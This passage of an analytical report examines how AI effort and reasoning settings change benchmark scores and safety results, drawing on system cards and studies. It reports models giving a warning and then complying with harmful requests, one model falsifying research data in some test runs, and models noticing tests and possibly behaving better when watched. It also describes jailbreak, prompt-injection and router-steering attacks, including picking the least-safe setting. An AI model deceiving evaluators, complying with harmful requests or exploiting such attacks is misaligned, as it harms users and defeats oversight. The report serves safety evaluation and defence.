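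That reasoning is sound for scores alone, but it also means a high score is not evidence of manipulation. Maier gives no example of a provider raising effort for tests. Providers can change effort, as Anthropic did with its Claude Code default, but this does not show that any of them treats benchmarks differently.

Recording time and tokens as well as scores can help testers check whether a model ran at the effort level they requested. GPT-6 Astra's results on the Intelligence Index differ widely between levels, and it used more than five times as many output tokens at max as at low. If OpenAI had recognised the tests and run them all at max regardless of the level requested, those differences should have disappeared. The results don't rule out a smaller increase in effort at each level.

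A useful private test would compare a model's scores on public benchmark tasks with its scores on new tasks of similar difficulty. A much lower score on the new tasks would justify further investigation, though the drop could have other causes. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months. OpenAI made the new version because the model might have already encountered the older flaws, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit.

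Scores don't always fall on unseen tasks. According to Anthropic's card, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.6% on the public part of a legal benchmark and 10.4% on a part that the benchmark's makers had held back. The results give no sign that the public tasks got special treatment, although the two parts may differ in difficulty.

A more direct test would send each of many problems twice at the same effort level, once in its benchmark wording and once disguised as an ordinary request, then compare scores, response times and the number of reasoning tokens. If the benchmark versions consistently took more tokens and more time, that would suggest the provider was raising effort for them. A model that had memorized the answers would be more likely to finish quickly.

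The requests should come from ordinary customer accounts, since providers can give different customers different defaults. The tester would also need a regular supply of new problems, because a provider receives every problem sent to its model and could come to recognise even a private benchmark after repeated use.

### What testers and developers disclose

Independent testers often disclose more about effort than developers do in their launch posts. For GPT-6 Astra, the company Artificial Analysis lists the default effort level and gives the score, time per task and token use at every level. It also reports that running its index at max costs $6.24 per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) also published results on each part of the index for Claude Fable 5.1 at all its effort levels.

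The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests built around unfamiliar puzzles. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's scores at each effort level and shows the levels at which it solved each public task. It also says that the foundation ran the newest test, ARC-AGI-3, only at high effort because the testing window was short.

Other testers publish one result but state how they chose the effort level. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists max effort and the output token limit among its test settings. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* charts each model at its best-performing level. These descriptions help readers reproduce or interpret a result, but users still can't tell from them what score to expect at the default setting.

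Launch posts are less consistent. Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 gives the effort level next to three of its five FrontierCode 2.0 scores, with Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 at extra-high and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. It gives no level next to the scores for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so a reader of the table can't tell how their levels compare with the others.

Readers can tell from OpenAI's rule of reporting the maximum that its scores may not match the default, but not which effort level produced each score. OpenAI discloses that it ran its tests in a research environment or through the API, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different answers because its instructions and tools differ. It also discloses that on FrontierCode it told GPT-6 Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and follow the project's existing conventions, both of which FrontierCode grades. OpenAI says it did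 not optimise those instructions for the test.

The ARC-AGI-3 comparison shows why one rule for a whole table is not enough. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% using OpenAI's test software, which changed two settings. OpenAI says it made the changes to match real use better and did not target this test. The same row gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.2%, which ARC Prize had measured only at high effort. That was the best published result for Opus 5, but readers of the table could not tell whether it would have scored higher at another effort level.

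Claims about cost also depend on the effort level. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* reports that Anthropic estimated savings of 25% with Claude Fable 5.1 for customers who pay by the token and use the default effort. Artificial Analysis found that at max effort, Fable 5.1 cost about 20% more per task than Fable 5 ($3.76 compared with $3.14). A buyer who combined the score at max with the savings at the default would expect something that no single setting offers.

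## Can someone choose the setting that refuses least?

Someone can choose the setting that refuses least if a product offers several settings and one has weaker safeguards. Independent tests have found large differences in safeguards between settings, but the weaker setting was not always the same. Reasoning has made some models much harder to misuse and others easier. When a router chooses the setting, a user may be able to influence the choice by how they word a request.

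### Only as safe as the weakest setting

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply anyway, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that get the forbidden help.

Suppose a model's attack success rate is 30% at low effort, 10% at medium and 5% at high. A developer that tested only at high would report 5%, but someone looking for forbidden help can select low and succeed 30% of the time. If they don't know which setting is weakest, they can try each one. Assuming the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95), or about 40%. Once they know that low is weakest, three attempts at that setting give them about a 66% chance of at least one success.

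An average across settings would also understate the risk. If most customers use medium, the average will be close to 10%, but people seeking forbidden help can choose the setting that refuses least.

An attacker may not need to choose the setting, because a business that sets low effort for all its users to save money also gives them all the low setting's safeguards.

The argument applies to the whole product, so safeguards outside the model can change the result. A separate filter that checks every request and answer can work the same way at each effort level. The developer can also withhold a weak setting, or train the model until it refuses as reliably at that setting as at the others.

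### Tests in which reasoning helped

A test of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast found a large difference between the model with reasoning on and with it off. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report for the technology company Cisco, compared 15 closed models from five companies, counting Grok with and without reasoning as two. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran multi-turn attacks, which are conversations in which the attacker could change approach after a refusal.

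| Grok 4.1 Fast | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |

The success rate of multi-turn attacks was 44.83 percentage points lower with reasoning on. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. The study averaged about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, across about 97 conversations. Even if each conversation counted as only one attempt, the margin of error on each success rate would be at most about 10 points.

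The rate fell only about 10 points on single prompts, so a developer that tested both settings with single prompts alone would have missed most of the difference. Grok also remained fairly easy to attack with reasoning on. Its multi-turn rate was the third highest of the 15, behind Grok without reasoning and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product might add, and they deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the rates don't show how often people misuse Grok in practice. They also compared reasoning with no reasoning, not different effort levels. They argue that providers should disclose how such settings affect safety.

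In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested actual effort levels. They wrote versions of 100 harmful requests in which no single passage stated the request, so the model had to infer the purpose from several pieces of information. In some versions, a long stretch of unrelated text surrounded the pieces. The table gives the share of safe responses from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, averaged over three ways of dividing up each request.

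| Effort | No added text | About 64,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| low | 72% | 12% |
| medium | 91% | 40% |
| high | 92% | 63% |

Without added text, nearly all the gain came from moving from low to medium. Moving from medium to high added one point, or about 3 of 300 cases, which could easily be chance. In the long texts, high effort was much safer than medium, but the model still gave the harmful help in more than a third of cases.

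Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if an automated judge gave it the top score of 5 for fulfilling the harmful request, so poor or incomplete attempts to help counted as safe. Such attempts are probably more common at low effort, so this rule may have made low effort look safer than it was.

The researchers also read the written reasoning of the smaller gpt-oss-20b, using texts of about 16,000 tokens. The model failed to recognise the request as harmful in 72.7% of cases at low effort, 21.7% at medium and 13.0% at high. It gave a warning and then helped anyway in 20.3% of cases at low effort and 10.0% at high.

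When the researchers hid harmless requests in the same way, gpt-oss-20b worked out what the user wanted in at least 95% of cases, so poor comprehension does not explain these failures. Instead, the model often did not check whether it should help with the request it had worked out.

### Tests in which reasoning made models easier to attack

Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, found nearly the opposite. Yang tried four kinds of jailbreak on nine models, with thinking on and off, and almost every model was easier to attack with thinking on. On one set of harmful requests, for example, an automated attack against Alibaba's small Qwen3 8B succeeded 0.8% of the time with thinking off and 9.2% with it on. On a second set, the same attack's success rate rose from 13.0% to 26.0%.

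There were exceptions, such as another attack on the even smaller Qwen3 1.7B, which succeeded 75.6% of the time without thinking and 55.2% with it. Some of the largest gaps also came from comparing two different models. Yang compared a version of Meta's Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs with an ordinary Llama model. The first automated attack succeeded 39.0% of the time against the reasoning version and 0.2% against the ordinary one. That gap could come from the extra training as well as from the reasoning itself.

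In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a study of 32 open models for Huawei, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared a larger Llama model before and after it had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The success rate of one kind of attack rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after this training. This suggests that a developer can weaken a model's safeguards while teaching it to reason, whatever setting the user later picks.

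Yang also found that harmful answers tended to follow longer reasoning. This does not show that the length caused the harm, because a model can stop reasoning once it decides to refuse but still has to plan the answer if it decides to help.

According to Yang, about 80% of the harmful responses contained signs that the model had recognized the request as harmful. That figure is probably too high, because the list of signs included common phrases such as "is not", "never" and "cannot", which can appear in any text. About a third of the harmful responses mentioned an educational purpose, which is better evidence that a model's reasoning had led it to comply.

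Li and colleagues also compared the same model with thinking on and off. They counted a response as unsafe if either the written reasoning or the final answer contained harmful material. Results from four models show how much this rule matters. The figures are the percentage of unsafe responses on SorryBench, a set of requests that a model should refuse.

| Model | Thinking on, reasoning and answer | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking off |
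|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.63% | 11.48% | 8.79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.88% | 13.30% | 7.03% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.43% | 9.25% | 6.47% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 12.31% | 9.12% | 14.92% |
| Average | 16.31% | 10.79% | 9.30% |

On average, thinking seems to raise the rate of harmful output by 7 points, but by only 1.5 points when only final answers are counted. In many of the extra cases, the model wrote something harmful while reasoning and then gave a safe answer. The harmful reasoning matters if the user can read it, as with an open model, but much less if the provider hides it.

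The small average difference also hides opposite effects. With thinking on, the final answers of all three Qwen models were less safe, while those of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu, were safer. Someone who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that the setting hardly matters for any of these models.

Yang's results may have the same counting problem. The instructions to the automated judges included an example answer that contained the model's reasoning. If the judges also saw the reasoning in the tests, they had more text in which to find something harmful when thinking mode was on.

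### Why the results differ

The type of request explains part of the disagreement. When a request is openly harmful, a well-trained model may refuse it without reasoning, so more effort makes little difference. Li and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b was almost perfectly safe on three sets of harmful requests even with thinking off. The same model scored 20 points higher at high effort than at low effort in Fu's short tests, where it had to work out what was being asked.

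Li and colleagues also tested attacks that tamper with the start of the model's reply so that it seems to have already agreed. On one set of requests, the strongest version succeeded against gpt-oss-120b 35.2% of the time with thinking off and never with thinking on, although turning thinking on made no visible difference against plain requests. In their examples, when a model could reason before replying, it noticed the problem and changed course.

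The other main difference is what a model has learned to do with its reasoning. It can use extra tokens to check whether a request is harmful or to work out how to fulfil it. An effort setting changes how much the model reasons, but doesn't determine which of these it does.

Yang's attempted remedy supports this explanation. Added text made the model begin its reasoning by checking whether the request was safe. The first automated attack's success rate against Qwen3 8B then fell from 9.2% to zero on one set of requests and from 26.0% to 0.6% on the other. Thinking was still on, so reasoning itself had not made the model unsafe.

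Yang found no explicit safety checks in the Qwen3 models' reasoning before the change, but found them in 69% of cases afterwards. Yang searched for set phrases, some of them similar to the added text, so it could have missed checks worded differently. The fall in successful attacks doesn't depend on that search.

The gpt-oss models seem to have learned to use extra reasoning differently. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the models recognised harm more often as effort rose, without any added instruction. The researchers caution that they only observed this pattern and did not prove that better recognition caused the safer responses.

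Training a model to refuse more can also make it less useful. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of a small reasoning model with extra safety training. The better one raised the share of safe responses to the disguised requests from 34.2% to 82.3%, but it also refused 41.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original. The setting that refuses most may be refusing too much, so a fair comparison of settings should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

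These studies show that a developer can't assume that high effort is safer, or that a result at one setting applies to the rest. They don't show which setting refuses least on the leading models of late 2026, because they mostly tested small open models or older commercial ones, and only Fu's team compared low, medium and high.

### Refusing and failing to help

A model can look safer because it has become worse at carrying out the harmful request. Yang, Cao and colleagues found this when they compressed three open reasoning models to save memory (*On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, September 2026). Compression is not an effort setting, but the same effect could make tests of lower-effort settings misleading.

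The researchers tried six compression methods and had another model rate how harmful each response was on a six-point scale. One method, which discards much of the model's stored record of earlier text, cut the average rating of an 8-billion-parameter model from 2.92 to 0.78 on one set of jailbreaks. It also cut the model's score on competition mathematics from 46.67% to 20%.

Compression rarely made the models refuse more often. Instead, they tried to comply and produced something that didn't work. With the most damaging type of compression, refusals became less common. The apparent improvement in safety came mostly from lost ability, and it could disappear if a later version did the same job better. One of the three models, QwQ-32B, became slightly more harmful under several methods that left its reasoning largely intact.

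Yang and colleagues used only 50 prompts in each of their two sets of jailbreaks and no model larger than 32 billion parameters. They did not test whether low effort produces the same kind of failed attempts.

The distinction also means the weakest setting can depend on what someone wants from the model. Suppose a model complies with 30 of 100 forbidden requests at low effort, and 3 of the answers would work. At high effort, it complies with only 10, but 5 of the answers would work. Someone who wants working attack software would do better with high effort, while someone who wants offensive text would choose low, because almost any answer will do.

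A single attack success rate can combine refusals with failed attempts to help, so at each setting a tester would have to record how often the model refuses, how often it tries to help and fails, and how often it gives help that works.

### GPT-5 and the choice behind the screen

A router can choose the setting for the user, but the user's request may affect its choice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT's router sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a model that reasoned for longer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess".

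Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. They could not tell from the name which of its models had answered, and many complained that they had lost control. Some suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them. OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o for paying "pro" users, said it had fixed faults in the routing, and raised usage limits.

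According to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025), the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools needed and the user's explicit intent, so a user's wording was meant to influence the choice. This helps someone who wants a quick reply to a simple question, but an attacker could also try to exploit it.

On August 19, 2025, Adversa AI claimed that the wording of a prompt could steer GPT-5's router to a model with weaker safeguards. Adversa sells AI security services, so it had a commercial reason to publicise such a weakness. An OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop about the company's own testing of GPT-5, but that was in response to a different report on the model's security, by the company SPLX.

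Adversa's claim is hard to check from outside. If a harmful request fails in one wording and succeeds in another, the router may have sent the second to a weaker model. Or the same model may have handled both and responded differently to the new wording, or given a different answer on the second attempt. To tell these apart, a tester would need a reliable record of which model handled each request.

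A router can also strengthen safeguards by sending risky requests to a stricter model. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), an investigation by one outside analyst, reports that in September 2025 ChatGPT sent some conversations meant for GPT-5 to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety without telling the user. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT said the switch was for sensitive and emotional topics. If the investigation is right, even a router meant to protect people left them unsure which model was answering.

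### Three ways to misuse a router

Researchers can study routing more directly with open-source routers, because they can see each decision. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested four of them, each choosing between a strong model, GPT-4o, and a weaker and cheaper one, Mixtral-8x7B. For every query, the router estimates the chance that the strong model would give the better answer. It uses the strong model if that chance is above a threshold:

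send to the strong model if *P*(strong model is better) ≥ α

Here α is the threshold, which the researchers set so that half of the normal queries went to each model. An attacker adds text to a query to push the estimate to the other side of the threshold. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three harms:

- higher cost, when a simple query goes to the expensive model
- worse answers, when a difficult query goes to the weak model
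- weaker safeguards, when a harmful request goes to the model that refuses less

In the first two cases, the researchers imagine an attacker who intercepts and alters another person's queries. That takes more access than the third case requires, where the attacker is the user.

The table gives the highest success rate among the attacks on each router. An attack succeeded if a query that would have gone to one model went to the other. The first two columns use school mathematics problems and the third uses 250 harmful prompts.

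| How the router decides | Higher cost | Worse answers | Weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small text classifier | 98.6% | 74.2% | 23.4% |
| Scores learned for each model and query | 99.2% | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| Similarity to earlier queries | 89.6% | 71.4% | 44.8% |
| A language model's prediction | 85.8% | 29.8% | 35.8% |

Pushing queries to the strong, expensive model was easiest. The added text tended to make simple queries look complex, and these routers send complex-looking queries to the strong model. The person asking may benefit from better answers, while the business pays more. Pushing queries to the cheaper model was harder, and some attacks had the opposite of the intended effect.

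When it worked, the damage could be large. On the second router in the table, the system's score on the mathematics problems fell from 38.0 to 15.1, close to the weak model's score of 14.

The safety results show the weakest-setting argument in numbers. On its own, the weak model complied with 76% of the harmful prompts and the strong model with 10.4%. If *w* is the share of prompts that goes to the weak model, the success rate for the whole system should be about:

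success rate = *w* × 76% + (1 − *w*) × 10.4%

With half of the prompts going to each model, the formula gives 43.2%, and the researchers measured 42.8% on the second router before any manipulation. Their best attack sent 96.2% of the prompts to the weak model. For that split, the formula gives 73.5%, and they measured 73.4%. The attack raised the figure by sending nearly all the prompts to the model that was already unsafe, without making either model less safe.

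Even when nobody manipulated the router, the system was far less safe than its strong model, because half of the harmful prompts went to the weak model. A developer that tested only the strong model would have reported 10.4%.

These results don't show how GPT-5 would have behaved. OpenAI's router is a different system, and the gap between its models' safeguards may be smaller than the one between GPT-4o and Mixtral. Zhang and colleagues mention Adversa's claim about GPT-5 as an example but did not test it.

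### How RerouteGuard works

The researchers' defence, RerouteGuard, is a filter that checks each query before it reaches the router. They trained a small language model on pairs of queries to tell whether both were the same kind, either normal or containing text from an attack.

The filter compares each new query with four normal queries and blocks it if it classifies the query as different from more than half of them. This takes about 0.009 seconds, less than any of the four routers takes to make its own decision.

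The filter detected nearly 100% of the attacks in the main tests. The alternatives did much worse. A filter that looks for unlikely text missed every attack written in readable language. Another, which Meta built to detect jailbreaks and similar attacks, caught most of the altered queries but also flagged nearly all the normal ones.

RerouteGuard also sometimes blocks innocent queries. Zhang and colleagues report an average false-alarm rate of under 2.5% in one place and under 4% in another. On difficult but genuine questions, the rate was about 4%.

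Even a low false-alarm rate matters if attacks are rare. Suppose one query in 1,000 is an attack and the filter has a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. It would catch the attack but also block about 25 normal queries, so about 96% of the blocked queries would be harmless. A business could limit the inconvenience by sending suspicious queries to the strong model instead of blocking them, but that would help an attacker who wants to raise the business's costs.

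Attackers who designed their text to evade the filter still failed every time when they could see only its scores, but they succeeded in 26% to 32% of cases when they had full access to its inner workings. The main tests used new examples from the same three attack methods as the training data, so they don't show how well the filter would detect a new method.

The researchers trained and tested RerouteGuard on ordinary questions that attackers pushed towards the strong model. They did not measure whether it stops harmful requests on their way to the weak one. Such a request might contain only a plausible preference for a fast reply, and a filter that blocked every request with that preference would also block many legitimate users.

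This kind of filter also can't protect a product with an effort menu, where the user can select the weaker setting without disguising anything. Improving the weaker option's safeguards would help in both cases. If Mixtral had refused as reliably as GPT-4o, the success rate in the formula would have been 10.4% whichever model the router chose.

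## Do developers test safety at each setting?

Anthropic and OpenAI test some safety properties at more than one setting, but neither runs every safety test at every effort level. Anthropic reports some results separately for thinking on and thinking off, and OpenAI reports many of its results at maximum effort. A business that uses the default setting often can't find a safety result for it.

### What two system cards report

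Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, from September 2026, show how uneven the testing is. Both companies have since released newer models.

Some of the tests concern prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. The table is based on the cards' text and excludes their charts, which may cover more levels. "Not stated" means the text doesn't specify a setting. Opus 5 runs with thinking on at high effort by default, and Artificial Analysis lists medium as the default for GPT-6 Astra.

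| Model | Test | Setting | Separate results? | Default included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Prompt injection against three kinds of agent | thinking on and off | yes | effort level not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | Prompt injection, outside benchmark | thinking on | no | effort level not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | Refusing harmful computer tasks | thinking on and off | no, averaged | effort level not stated |
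| Claude Opus 5 | Refusing harmful coding tasks | not stated | no | not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | Bias about social groups | thinking off | no | no |
| GPT-6 Astra | Refusals and jailbreaks | not stated | no | not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Prompt injection | not stated | no | not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Honesty about its own work | max | no | not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Factual errors | several, some very low | in words only | not stated |
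| GPT-6 Astra | Exploiting known software flaws | several | lowest level only | not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Expert-supervised attacks on real software | ultra | no | no |
| GPT-6 Astra | Deception, tested by Apollo Research | extra-high and max | for one measure | not stated |

Averaging results across settings can hide a setting that is less safe. Claude Opus 5 refused 93.75% of harmful computer tasks, averaged over runs with and without thinking. The average would be the same if it had refused every task with thinking on and 87.5% with thinking off. Anthropic compares this average with a rate of 85.71% for Claude Mythos 5, which it tested only with thinking on, so some of the eight-point gap could come from the difference in settings.

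Testing at only one setting can miss a change in a model's behavior, as Anthropic's test of political even-handedness shows. Anthropic gave the model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints and checked whether it treated both similarly. Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 when it had no system prompt. That gain came mainly from runs with thinking off, so a test with thinking on would have missed most of it.

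Differences in test conditions also make it hard to compare developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both used a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. In their cards, Anthropic reports a 2.0% chance for Opus 5, and OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used 1,810. Anthropic tested its models without added safeguards, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Anthropic states that thinking was on for every model, and OpenAI doesn't specify an effort level in its text. Both cards also include a result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other.

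### Prompt injection with and without thinking

Anthropic's most detailed comparison covers agents that use a web browser, write code or operate a computer through its screen. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded without added safeguards.

| Agent | Opus 4.8, thinking on | Opus 4.8, off | Opus 5, on | Opus 5, off | Sonnet 5, on | Sonnet 5, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 31.5% | 17.8% | 3.70% | 4.30% | 0.93% | 1.01% |
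| Coding | 7.03% | 17.44% | 0.56% | 0.41% | 0.31% | 0.29% |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 6.21% | 0.54% | 0.39% | 2.25% | 6.04% |

With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.8 was easier to attack in the browser but harder to attack in coding. Both differences are probably too large to be due to chance. In the browser, attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 simulated situations and succeeded at least once in 81 with thinking on and 60 with it off. In coding, they had 200 attempts in each of 40 situations and succeeded at least once in 23 with thinking on and 38 with it off.

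Opus 4.8 ran without thinking by default on the API. If these results carry over there, that default was safer for browser agents but riskier for coding agents. A developer who tested only one kind of agent could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

The setting made much less difference on Opus 5. Attacks succeeded slightly more often in the browser with thinking off and slightly more often in coding with thinking on, but these differences are small enough to be chance. Sonnet 5 also had similar rates with thinking on and off in the browser and in coding. In computer use, attacks on it succeeded almost three times as often with thinking off, but that test had only 14 situations. Attackers succeeded at least once in seven of them with thinking off and in four with it on.

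Anthropic tested Mythos 5 only with thinking on. Attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time in the browser, nearly as often as against Opus 4.8, but only 0.45% of the time in coding. The card therefore doesn't show whether turning thinking off would have made Mythos 5 safer in the browser, as it did for Opus 4.8.

Added safeguards can make the setting matter less. Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, called auto mode, checks incoming material for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. With auto mode on, attacks against Opus 4.8 in the browser succeeded 0.08% of the time (one in 1,290 attempts) at both settings. None succeeded against Opus 5. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran this test, checks incoming material even when auto mode is off, so its users never faced the 31.5% rate.

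Weaker safeguards left more of the gap between settings. When Anthropic added only the check on incoming material to its coding test, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 2.09% with thinking on and 4.11% with it off, so attacks still succeeded about twice as often with thinking off.

How attacks are developed may also affect which setting looks safer. Gray Swan's software developed the coding attacks against earlier models and then reused them on the newer ones, so attacks made for Opus 5 might succeed more often. Similarly, an attack developed against a model with thinking on may work less well with thinking off. A fairer comparison would use attacks developed separately for each setting.

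A safety result at one setting of an old model is a poor guide to the same setting of a new one, because a new model can do better on some tests and worse on others. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that these models resisted prompt injection better than earlier ones. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

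### Why one level is not enough

Testing a model at low effort can make it look less dangerous than it is. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a score that is too low could lead them to choose weak safeguards.

OpenAI's tests of cyberattack skills show that the number of tokens models use can change which one looks more dangerous. ExploitGym asks a model to turn each of 869 known software flaws into a working attack. GPT-6 Sol did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol when both used similar numbers of tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached 30.3% when it used many more tokens, while GPT-6 Sol's highest result was 22.1%.

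Refusals can also keep a model's score on a safety test below a warning level. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 63.33% of OpenAI's questions about practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers, to allow for knowledge the model might have withheld, the score rose to 90%. Low effort could similarly keep a score below a warning level, and adjusting for refusals would not correct for that.

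OpenAI's experts tested GPT-6 Astra on real software using Codex, the company's coding agent. They ran it at an effort level called ultra, with up to 64 copies of the agent working under it, and supervised without suggesting ideas. After 29 hours, the model had broken into a test version of a widely used browser, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A low-effort test might have ended long before the model succeeded.

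However, models don't always do best at the highest effort level, as Claude Fable 5's results on a business simulation showed. On ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra got full marks at every level OpenAI tried, including the lowest.

Testing only at max creates the opposite problem, because a model may behave worse at the level most people use. Fu and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b gave safe responses to disguised harmful requests much less often at low effort than at high. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with an especially large reduction at very low reasoning settings. Testing only at max would have missed both findings.

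OpenAI's honesty results do not show whether it tests safety at each setting. In one test, a model gets a task that normally needs a web search, but its search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final answer does not disclose that. In the latest version of the test, GPT-6 Astra failed 1.6% of the time at maximum effort and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8% of the time. OpenAI's text gives no figure for medium effort, the default, so customers who use that setting have to assume that the improvement carries over.

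Testing several configurations can also reveal a weakness that the finished product hides. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit SecureBio tested versions of one model with different safeguards. An early version with the outer filters turned off rarely refused requests for help evading screening meant to prevent biological misuse. Every version with full safeguards refused them. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request even without the filters.

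These versions differed in their safeguards, but the same reasoning applies to versions that differ in effort level. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have found nothing wrong, and the model's safety would have depended entirely on its filters. OpenAI corrected the fault before release because outside testers had compared configurations.

### When a model recognises the test

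Another difficulty is that models mention more often at high effort that they may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in six simulated situations. According to OpenAI's card, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at extra-high effort and 50.6% at max. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at extra-high effort.

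If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a high-effort test could make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. In one of Apollo's tasks, GPT-6 Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Because Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days, Apollo did not treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that the model was well or badly behaved.

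The rise from 41.1% to 50.6% could come from longer reasoning alone, which gives a model more chances to mention a test, so it doesn't prove that max effort makes a model better at spotting tests. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a mention in every 1,000 tokens. The chance of at least one mention is then about 40% in 10,000 tokens and 51% in 14,000, so a model that reasoned 40% longer would show a similar rise without being any better at spotting tests. Mentions could also undercount recognition at low effort, where a model might recognise a test but have no room to write about it.

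More realistic tests can reduce the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given Codex and had the new model, Astra, continue them in a simulated environment. Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of these tasks. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of 53%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the fall was about 57%. Mentions of a test therefore do not explain the improvement, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

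A developer could compare effort levels the same way, by replaying one set of real tasks at low, medium and max and measuring misbehaviour both overall and in the tasks where the model never mentioned a test.

### What it would cost to test every level

Conley and Chang found that reasoning made Grok much harder to attack. They proposed that providers publish the effects of deployment settings on safety alongside their capability benchmarks. A business choosing low effort to save money could then see how much safety it was giving up. Developers would also have a reason to fix a weak setting before publishing an embarrassing result.

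The main objection to testing safety at every effort level is the number of tests required. Recent models have up to six levels, and developers already run many tests. Anthropic's coding test used 8,000 attempts for each combination of thinking mode and safeguards. Running it at five effort levels, with and without the added check, would take 80,000 attempts.

Testing all five levels should cost less than five times as much as testing only at max, because lower levels use fewer tokens. Based on GPT-6 Astra's token use on the Artificial Analysis index, testing every level would cost about 2.6 times as much as testing only at max, and 7.7 times as much as testing only at medium. The ratios may differ for safety tests, since a refusal can be short at any level.

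Some safety tests are harder to repeat at every effort setting. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, counting only the computation by the model under attack. Expert testers' time is even scarcer. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio had less than three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra. If they had to cover more settings in the same time, they could run fewer tests at each one.

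Splitting a fixed number of tests across effort levels makes the result at each level less certain. If attacks succeed 10% of the time, 1,000 attempts at one level give a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. Dividing those attempts equally among five levels raises the margin at each level to about 4.2 points, which makes a real difference between two levels easier to miss. With many tests at many levels, some differences would also appear by chance.

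A developer can run fewer tests by treating a result at one setting as a guide to another. OpenAI did this in 2025 with the pro version of GPT-5, which ran the same reasoning model with more parallel work. It considered the reasoning model's safety results strong proxies for the pro version and did not repeat the tests. That may have been reasonable, but the results for Opus 4.8 show that turning thinking on or off can change the risk a great deal. Testing a small sample at both settings would show whether such an assumption is safe.

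### Testing three levels instead

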